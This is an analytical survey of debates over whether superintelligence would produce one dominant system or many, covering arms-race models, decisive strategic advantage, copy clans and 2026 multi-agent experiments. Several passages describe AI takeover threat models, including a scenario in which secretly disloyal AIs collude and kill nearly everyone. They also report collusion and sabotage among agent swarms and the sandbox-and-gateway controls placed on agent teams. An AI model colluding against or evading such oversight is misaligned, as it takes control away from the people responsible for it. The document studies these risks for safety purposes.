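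Hanson argued that the chapter's fears follow from these trends and have little to do with whether the young are machines. He quoted the passage about machines that are superior to people in manufacturing, science and strategy, and replaced "machines" with "descendants". In the version he quoted, people can't negotiate because they could offer nothing that the machines couldn't produce more effectively themselves. The printed chapter has the chimpanzees and dolphins instead, so Hanson probably worked from a draft. The change improved the chapter, because somebody who is worse at everything can still have something worth selling, like the slower tax preparer Alice the lawyer hired.

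He then compared the chapter's remedy to political totalitarianism. Political totalitarians control social institutions in detail to prevent political change they don't want. "Value totalitarians", as he called them, would control everything that affects values, and would give up growth in human power until they were certain of that control. He noted that the plan needs AI with a transparent design to arrive early and work efficiently. The plan also requires that either every team building AI settles on good values, or the first team to succeed has good values and then halts everyone else's work.

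Hanson pointed out that solving Friendly AI isn't enough, because somebody also has to deal with everyone who hasn't solved it. The surveys had left this unsaid, and a reader of the chapter could easily think of Friendly AI as just a technical problem that a careful team might solve. Hanson doubted that the approach was feasible and was wary of the concentration of power it would require, but he accepted it as one possible response to future conflicts between generations.

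His condition is too strict if the aim is only to keep people safe. In 2008 Yudkowsky had described a less demanding case, in which a mostly Friendly population of AIs restrains the few hostile ones. This requires neither unanimous agreement nor a team that stops all the others. The word "totalitarian" is also somewhat unfair to people who wanted values to keep improving. Yudkowsky and colleagues had called static moral values "clearly undesirable". But a single system that decides which changes in values count as improvements has the kind of power that worried Hanson, however open-minded its designers were.

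The person who reposted Hanson's comment didn't endorse it. They replied that calling a computer virus our "child" would be no reason to treat it like one, so Hanson needed to show that AIs would resemble descendants in the ways that matter. The poster also rejected the comparison with brainwashing, arguing that if one method of building an AI produces a friendly mind and another an unfriendly one, whoever chooses between them determines the AI's values either way.

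A second reader thought Hanson underestimated how different minds could be. Human generations have disagreed about which gods to worship and which enemies they may kill, the reader argued, but not about whether to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computers. Another reader observed that children rarely have both the power and the desire to exterminate their parents, and that parents would probably find value totalitarianism much more attractive if children often had both.

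One reader complained that Hanson had confused brain emulations, whose values come with them, with AIs that only borrow some ideas from the brain, but Hanson had read the chapter correctly on this point. In the sentence Hanson objected to, Muehlhauser and Salamon list whole brain emulations among the systems that may have no clear place for programmers to specify good goals. The reader's point is still a good one, because an emulation of a decent person starts out with decent values even if nobody can locate them in the code.

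These replies are mostly about whether AI values would be worse than those of earlier descendants. They do not address Hanson's condition about the teams, although it was his most practical point.

### Why developers might not agree

Some people around the Singularity Institute had already considered whether all the teams could agree. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) discussed proposals to slow AI research through regulation. Critics expected these proposals to fail because countries would compete, as they had over nuclear weapons. Shulman considered how software that can think as well as a person differs from a bomb, so that the nuclear precedent might make people either too optimistic or too pessimistic about regulation.

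In the outline of a longer paper, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) worried mainly about rapid progress after an intelligence explosion, when a rival only a few months behind may be many generations of technology behind. They were less worried about robot soldiers, because a country slightly behind in drones can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that such gaps are realistic. The first five nuclear powers held their first tests in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union was four years behind the United States despite extensive spying on the Manhattan Project, and Britain was seven years behind although it had taken part in the project. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, a four-year lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. If capability doubled every three months, as it might in the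 growth era Hanson predicted, the same lead would make the leader more than 65,000 times as capable.

Shulman and Armstrong concluded that an agreement would be more valuable for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence has been fairly stable, so one more nuclear power isn't an overwhelming threat to everyone else. But an AI that could start an intelligence explosion would put every country at risk as soon as someone built it, from an accident or from whoever controlled it.

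An arms race makes accidents more likely because the whole world shares the risk while the winner keeps most of the benefit. Developers can give their AIs more computers to run them faster or in greater numbers, but people then can't follow what the AIs are doing. The country that is most optimistic about the risks, or cares least about them, will tend to take the lead. As an invented example, suppose each project would tolerate some risk of disaster between zero and 20 per cent, with every level equally likely, and the project that tolerates the most risk always wins. The average risk is then 10 per cent with one project, about 13 per cent with two, and about 18 per cent with ten.

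The number of projects therefore matters even if only one AI ever becomes superintelligent. The surveys usually describe many developers competing before the intelligence explosion and one system remaining afterwards. This combination is particularly bad because competition makes developers careless, and no rival AIs remain that might protect people.

An agreement on AI would also be harder to enforce than one on nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, conspicuous equipment, but AI research needs skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines throughout every member country. Other countries can punish a state that breaks a nuclear treaty, but a state that secretly started an intelligence explosion might become too strong for anyone to punish. Because AI has many other uses, voters would be reluctant to give it up over a distant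 danger.

McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, was even more pessimistic about treaties. McGinnis, a law professor, was answering the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had urged people to give up technologies that might lead to AI beyond human control. McGinnis argued that if the United States stopped by itself, less scrupulous countries would have more reason to continue. A worldwide ban would have to bind states such as Iran and North Korea, which diplomats had failed to talk out of their nuclear programmes. It would also be much harder to verify than a nuclear treaty, because there are many possible routes to AI and the research "can be done in a garage".

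Joy had suggested that scientists take something like a Hippocratic oath. McGinnis expected many to refuse because they didn't share Joy's fears, and others to break the oath when industry offered them enough money. He expected governments to overrule some of the rest for national defence. He also thought that even scientists who wanted to keep the oath would often not be able to tell which discoveries would lead to dangerous AI.

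McGinnis proposed instead that the American government fund research on friendly AI, with expert panels choosing among projects as they do in medicine. If AI from this programme kept a head start in computing power, it could help people find ways to prevent the dangers of other AIs. Muehlhauser and Salamon gave their Friendly AI the larger role of permanently preventing other AIs. McGinnis's system would only help defend against them, so his plan could work in a world with many AIs.

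It would still need the head start, which is hard to count on under McGinnis's own argument. If anyone can make progress in a garage, the next breakthrough could come from anywhere. His plan is more plausible if research is cheap but running a powerful AI takes a huge number of computers, since a rich government could then stay ahead. But inspectors could also find that many computers more easily, so a treaty would be easier to verify than he thought.

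Companies might be no easier to restrain than countries. When Shulman and Armstrong's outline appeared online, a reader asked whether they should also consider a corporate arms race, and gave IBM as an example. One of Muehlhauser's readers hoped that markets would help, since few customers want unsafe machines, but thought the military might be an exception. The same reader warned that if one group alone gave up dangerous research, others might take the lead, and that the world might not manage to coordinate until shortly before advanced AI arrived.

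If unanimous agreement is this unlikely, the only remaining way to meet Hanson's condition is for the first successful team to stop all the others. That may be why the surveys emphasize the first system so much. Shulman and Armstrong mention a version of this in which early AIs give some countries a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe. Those countries might use their advantage to enforce safety rules, and everyone could then take the later steps more slowly. Shulman and Armstrong also warn that such a national monopoly might make a totalitarian government permanent.

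### Which conclusions need a single first system

The surveys' main conclusions differ a good deal in how much they depend on one system getting far ahead.

| Conclusion | If there are many superintelligences |
|---|---|
| Almost any AI will try to protect itself and gain resources | Still true, and rivals give it more reason to |
| Human values are hard to specify | Still true |
| AIs may take what people need to live without wishing them harm | Still possible, though some AIs might defend people |
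| Confining one AI only buys time | Still true, since each new AI is another chance of escape |
| A race rewards careless developers | Still true, but the winner gets less |
| The first superintelligence must be safe | False if later AIs can contain it |
| A Friendly AI can permanently prevent unsafe ones | False unless it can overpower or lead the others |
| The first AI should carry out the combined wishes of humanity | Unnecessary if different AIs can represent different people |

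Differential intellectual progress, Muehlhauser and Salamon's term for making safety research advance faster than AI itself, is useful in either case but calls for different research in each. If only the first team matters, a safety method can be expensive and difficult, as long as that team uses it. With many teams, the method has to be cheap and easy enough for careless ones to adopt, and publishing it would help.

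Whether people should hope for many superintelligences depends on how likely each one is to have good values. Suppose five projects each have the same, independent chance of producing one with good values. The first AI may decide everything. Alternatively, five equally strong AIs may hold one another in check, so that three good ones are enough. Or a single bad one may cause a catastrophe that the rest can't prevent, so that all five have to be good.

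| Chance that each AI has good values | First AI decides | Majority decides | All five must be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 59% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 17% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0.2% |

Having many AIs improves the odds only if a majority can control the rest and each AI is more likely than not to be good. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought a self-improving AI would be harmful unless researchers first learned how to give it good goals. On that view, the bottom row is the realistic one, and letting one careful team decide is better than relying on a majority of ordinary teams. Hanson's optimism about a world of many AIs doesn't rest on this calculation, because he expected law to keep the peace even among AIs whose values people disliked.

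The resulting AIs would also have to be independent, which is doubtful because software can be copied. If four of the projects copy the leader's design, all five AIs will probably share its strengths and mistakes. If one had bad goals, the other four might well have the same goals and so no reason to stop it.

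## 2013 to 2026: how later work took up the question

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, published a year after the last of the surveys, Yudkowsky (2013) also tried to determine, among other things, whether rival projects can copy a leader's design. In 2008 he had mostly argued his own side against Hanson, but in the 2013 paper he set out what would have to be true for either of them to be right.

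### Two extreme takeoffs

Yudkowsky began this part of the paper by asking why the most advanced country doesn't get further and further ahead, if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge. China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year at the time and Australia's by 3, because China could easily import what others already knew. Chimpanzees had no such way of catching up with early humans. Yudkowsky then described two opposite extremes for AI.

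| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leading projects | Few | Very many |
| AI designs | Too different to exchange improvements | Similar enough to trade code and knowledge |
| Discoveries | Projects keep them secret | Selling them pays better than hoarding them |
| Source of an AI's improvement | Mostly its own work on itself | Mostly the world economy and published research |
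| A very large AI | Remains one system with one set of goals | Splits into parts with goals of their own |
| A competitor seven days behind | Finds itself hopelessly outclassed | Soon catches up |
| Result | A singleton | Much trade and no global coordination |

Yudkowsky pointed out that the rows need not go together. Projects might be few and secretive and still build such similar systems that one stolen file would let a laggard catch up. One row might also outweigh all the others. If a simple trick gave its finder superintelligence within five seconds, nobody else would find it in that time, however many projects there were. Yudkowsky didn't believe in a trick that good, but he did expect large returns, and this was his main reason for leaning towards the local extreme. Open-source chess programs, which improved faster because their authors shared ideas, had moved him some way towards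 Hanson's view. He also thought the balance might be close enough for policy to tip it.

Fermi's pile also shows how large returns could keep growth local. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, when the products of fission break down. The Chicago pile could not have sustained its reaction without these delayed neutrons, so its output took two minutes to double. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given the same multiplication factor k on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories before each improvement resembles the slow pile, and it shares its suppliers with its rivals. An AI that can rewrite its own code, or buy or steal time on existing servers, resembles the fast one.

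Yudkowsky's global takeoff would not necessarily be good for people. New algorithms don't transfer to human brains, so humans might be left like a country that bars foreign investment and stays poor while the rest of the world grows rich. But he conceded that partial success would be worth something in a global takeoff, a point the surveys had missed. One Friendly AI among a million cooperating AIs would put about a millionth of the universe to uses that people value, which he considered quite a lot. In a local takeoff, the winner would take everything. His concession assumes that the AIs cooperate, because a Friendly AI among a million hostile ones might not keep its share.

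### A race that ends with the first AI

Shulman and Armstrong worried about careless developers in their 2011 outline, and with Bostrom they modeled the problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

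A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the risk of disaster is

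1 − μ / (e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. More teams or more enmity raise the risk, and a larger μ lowers it, because cutting corners achieves less when skill matters more. The results for the other cases are messier. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these risks:

| Teams | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
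| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger in this model because it lets teams judge when to take risks. A team that knows it is weak can only win by taking them, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its own precautions to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception to the rule that more teams increase the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a lot, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

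The model has many builders, but only the first AI affects the outcome. It ends the race, and no later AI can contain its mistakes or share its gains. That assumption also affects how the teams behave, because enmity (e) depends partly on what the losers expect. A team's e is high if it expects that losing means living under the winner for ever, and lower if it expects to come second and still have a decent business. With five teams that know nobody's capability and μ = 2, cutting e from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 60 to 20 per cent. Believing that the first AI will decide everything can therefore make a race more dangerous, even if the belief is false.

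### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) devoted two chapters to the question. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* credits the book with the term "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The definition separates having the lead from using it, which earlier writers had often treated as the same thing.

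Whether the frontrunner gets such an advantage depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the usual gap between competitors, which in past technology races was typically a few months to a few years. Two projects are unlikely to be going through takeoff at the same time if it lasts days, but several probably will be if it lasts decades. Either outcome is possible for a takeoff of intermediate length. Bostrom thought a lead of months in reaching strong superintelligence might be enough to stop every competitor and establish a singleton.

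Thorstad describes one of the book's growth models, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. A rival that started from the same level 10.4 months later would have only just doubled its intelligence when the leader's had grown a thousandfold. Thorstad doubts that anything grows like this for long, because good ideas become harder to find. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014 only because research effort increased enormously, as the progress made per unit of effort fell eighteen-fold. If AI research behaves similarly, the leader meets the harder problems first and its followers have time to catch up. But the same trend could also reduce the number of competitors, since few organisations can pay eighteen times as much for each step.

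An agent with a decisive advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. Bostrom argued that an AI might hesitate less than people in power, who are usually unsure whether a bid for domination would succeed, have factions to keep happy, and care less about each further gain. An AI need not face any of these constraints. His argument is stronger for an AI acting on its own goals than for one that a government or company still controls, because the people in charge of the second kind would be as hesitant as anyone else.

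The book's chapter on multipolar scenarios, in which several powerful agents coexist, draws heavily on Hanson and on Shulman's work on superorganisms. Bostrom adds figures to Hanson's comparison with horses, noting that the United States had about 26 million in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s. He also warned that a multipolar outcome may not last, because a later technology could give one party a second chance at a decisive advantage, or the powers could merge by treaty. There may therefore be several powers a year after takeoff but only one a century later.

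### Clans and services

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) described the multipolar world in far more detail than anyone had attempted. Most "ems", his word for brain emulations, would be copies of fewer than a thousand people, and would live in a few dense cities and work for wages near subsistence. Their economy would double every month or so, and the whole era might last only a year or two in calendar time.

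Copy clans had a bigger role in the book than in Hanson's 2010 reply to Shulman. Members of a clan would trust one another more than they trusted outsiders, and the clan would advise them, manage their finances and bargain for them. But there would be hundreds of clans, and members of different clans would work in the same firms. Hanson still saw no reason for the largest clan to take over the others.

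The book also estimates how much time competitors would have to copy one another. A typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a human, so the calendar month it takes the economy to double would feel to the ems like about 83 years. Spies, defectors and rival engineers would therefore have what felt like a working lifetime to copy each advance, as long as they were ems too.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, proposed a different way for AI to be many systems rather than one in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that writers since Good had been wrong to picture a single agent that improves itself. AI research consists of many separate tasks, and engineers were already automating them one by one. If this continued, AI would speed up AI development without any one system rewriting itself, and users would get a growing collection of services,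 including one that produces new services. Together, these services could do anything a superintelligence could do, but the collection would not need goals of its own.

Drexler thought people could also use several superintelligent systems to check one another's work, provided that the systems differed in design and knowledge and could not build up a history of dealing with one another. This is a useful answer to the fear that AIs would collude against their overseers, because the overseers then know what they have to prevent.

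The usual objection to Drexler is that customers want agents. Someone who has to connect forty narrow services will work more slowly than a competitor whose AI carries out the whole task from one instruction. In December 2026 the objection looks stronger than it did in 2019. Leading companies now sell general models that work as agents, often for hours at a stretch, and the same model writes software, proves theorems and answers letters. Drexler predicted more accurately how AI research would speed up, with systems taking over more of the tasks while people still ran the laboratories. But his proposal that AI systems check one another requires variety among them, and a thousand services running on one model would have very little.

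### What goes wrong among many agents

By 2025, large numbers of AIs were already interacting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the dangers by the agents' incentives. Agents with the same goals can fail to coordinate, and agents with different goals can end up in conflict when a deal would have been better for both. Agents can also cooperate in ways people don't want, as when pricing programs that are supposed to compete keep prices high. This last danger undermines the hope that AIs will hold each other in check, which several authors between 2008 and 2012 had relied on without explaining why AIs would do so.

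Experiments have found such failures even among copies of one model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in swarms of agents that all ran on its model Claude. The agents worked together efficiently when each could treat the others as tools, sending a well-defined request and getting back a result. They had trouble when they had to treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and nobody in charge. This supports Hanson against Shulman on one point, that copies don't automatically form a united group. It is weaker evidence about the superorganisms in Shulman's paper, whose founders would choose members for their loyalty and test them first. Anthropic also warned that small quirks that are harmless in one agent might compound among many.

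General intelligence might also first appear in a group. *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, calls this hypothesis patchwork AGI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.) Agents that each fall short of general intelligence would reach it together by trading skills and dividing up tasks, and testing each agent separately would miss the moment when it happened. The paper proposes running agents inside controlled markets, with records that people can audit, reputations that agents can lose, and limits on contact with the outside. Hutter's virtual world had an operator with similar powers, and both raise the question of how whoever runs the system keeps control once the agents are cleverer.

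*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, treats the explosion as a matter of population, as Solomonoff had. It estimates that the computing power available for running AIs was growing about 2.5 times a year and that the cost of running a model of given ability was falling tenfold a year, so the number of AI researchers could grow 25 times a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Growth of 25 times a year means doubling every 2.6 months, within the corrected range for Hanson's next growth era.

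A population that large could belong to thousands of owners or to one. The paper lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself. It recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. On this view, having many AIs doesn't protect anyone if they all take orders from the same person. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs rights would give them a reason to avoid conflict, but it wouldn't stop one human from owning most of the computers.

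### The case for a decisive lead

Many writers came to think that takeoff would be gradual and that this ruled out a single winner. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted a gradual takeoff for the sake of argument but argued that one project could still win. He supposed that technology would speed up smoothly, in many projects at once, to between 10 and 100 times its old pace. A lead of 3 years at 10 times the pace, or 0.3 years at 100 times, might then be enough, because either equals 30 years of progress at the old pace, and leads of about that size have let one nation dominate others before. A project can keep such a lead by hoarding its discoveries. Kokotajlo acknowledged that the argument fails if leaks also speed up tenfold or more, as they would with Hanson's fast-thinking spies.

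Tom Davidson of Forethought offered a newer defence in 2025, in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* He argues that the leading country's growth could speed up with its size, as a copy clan's would, until it had nearly everything without attacking anyone. Davidson adds that a country might manage this even if no single company could, because it can keep its chips and trade at home.

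Governments may find the idea attractive. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. It argues that every month of an American lead would matter, including for safety, because a tight race leaves no time for caution. The essay also concedes that the lead is easy to steal, saying that China can compete unless American laboratories become much better at protecting their secrets.

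In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, China steals the leading American company's model, and the two countries stay months apart in the AI race. In one of the two endings, each side's AI is secretly disloyal, and the two AIs strike a bargain and build a common successor, which later kills nearly everyone. The story thus goes from two superintelligences to one without either country winning the race, and their rivalry does nothing to protect people.

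### The competitors in December 2026

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Companies have also lost leads to competitors. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, the faster-growing company overtakes one five times its size in about a year and a half, so being first to market did not give OpenAI a self-reinforcing lead.

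This looks like Hanson's world, with many firms selling similar products, ideas spreading, and laggards catching up. That is a fair point against the scenario in which an unknown team's program suddenly gets far ahead of everyone else's. It is much weaker evidence about takeoff, because Yudkowsky's local extreme also begins with close competitors, with the runner-up only seven days behind when the growth starts. The two sides disagree about what happens to a small gap once AIs do most of the research, and until 2026 nobody had much evidence about that.

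METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared in November. A small team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

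So the feedback that Good described has begun inside a company, with people still involved. Estimates of its size run from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. I wouldn't put much weight on that drop as a sign that Anthropic is pulling ahead of other companies, because the range of estimates is so wide.

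By Kokotajlo's measure, even a clear doubling of Anthropic's pace would be far from decisive. Suppose Anthropic and a rival start level and the rival keeps to the old pace. At twice that pace, Anthropic would need 30 years to gain a 30-year lead. At 10 times the pace it would need a little over three years, and at 100 times less than four months. But the rival would probably speed up too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), thought the finding fitted what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying about their own work. If all the leading companies speed up together, the gaps between them may stay the same in months while each month matters more.

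The assessment is also evidence of secrecy. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Leading companies also keep stronger models for their own use. Mowshowitz pointed out that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, but that the internal models show otherwise. Competitors therefore know less about each other than the similarity of their products suggests. In the 2013 race model, such ignorance makes everyone a little safer, but it also keeps laggards from catching up, which fits the local extreme Yudkowsky described.

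### A thousand copies at work

Copy clans, or something like them, now exist. In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days under a researcher's direction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a repeat with 1,000 agents, all running an early version of the same model. One agent led and 999 helped, with no other instructions on how to organise the work. They claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database, and finished in 28.7 hours.

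That is about nine times as fast as the first proof, with a third as much generated text. The comparison favors the larger team, which had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. The task was also unusually well suited to teamwork, because it divides into parts and a computer can check each one. Even so, the result answers part of Hanson's doubt about merging the work of many copies, because these copies could share what they had learned in a file instead of merging their minds. Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed when agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, so the arrangement mattered as well as the model. The arrangement that worked, a lead with helpers, also avoided the dealings between equals that had gone badly in the August experiments.

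Whether such teams favour one winner depends on who can run them. If three companies have models of similar ability, each can assemble a thousand agents, and so can anyone with enough computers and an open-weight model some months behind. The advantage then goes to whoever has the most computing power, which companies can buy or governments can seize. But a company that keeps its best model private can put thousands of copies to work on the next one, as in Shulman's account of the leading emulation project. Its competitors will see the result only when the company releases something.

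In deciding who was in charge, the thousand agents counted as a single power, Anthropic, because the company could have stopped them all at once by closing one gateway. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer with no internet access, and could reach the model, the database and the shared files only through that gateway. A program checked every command before it ran.
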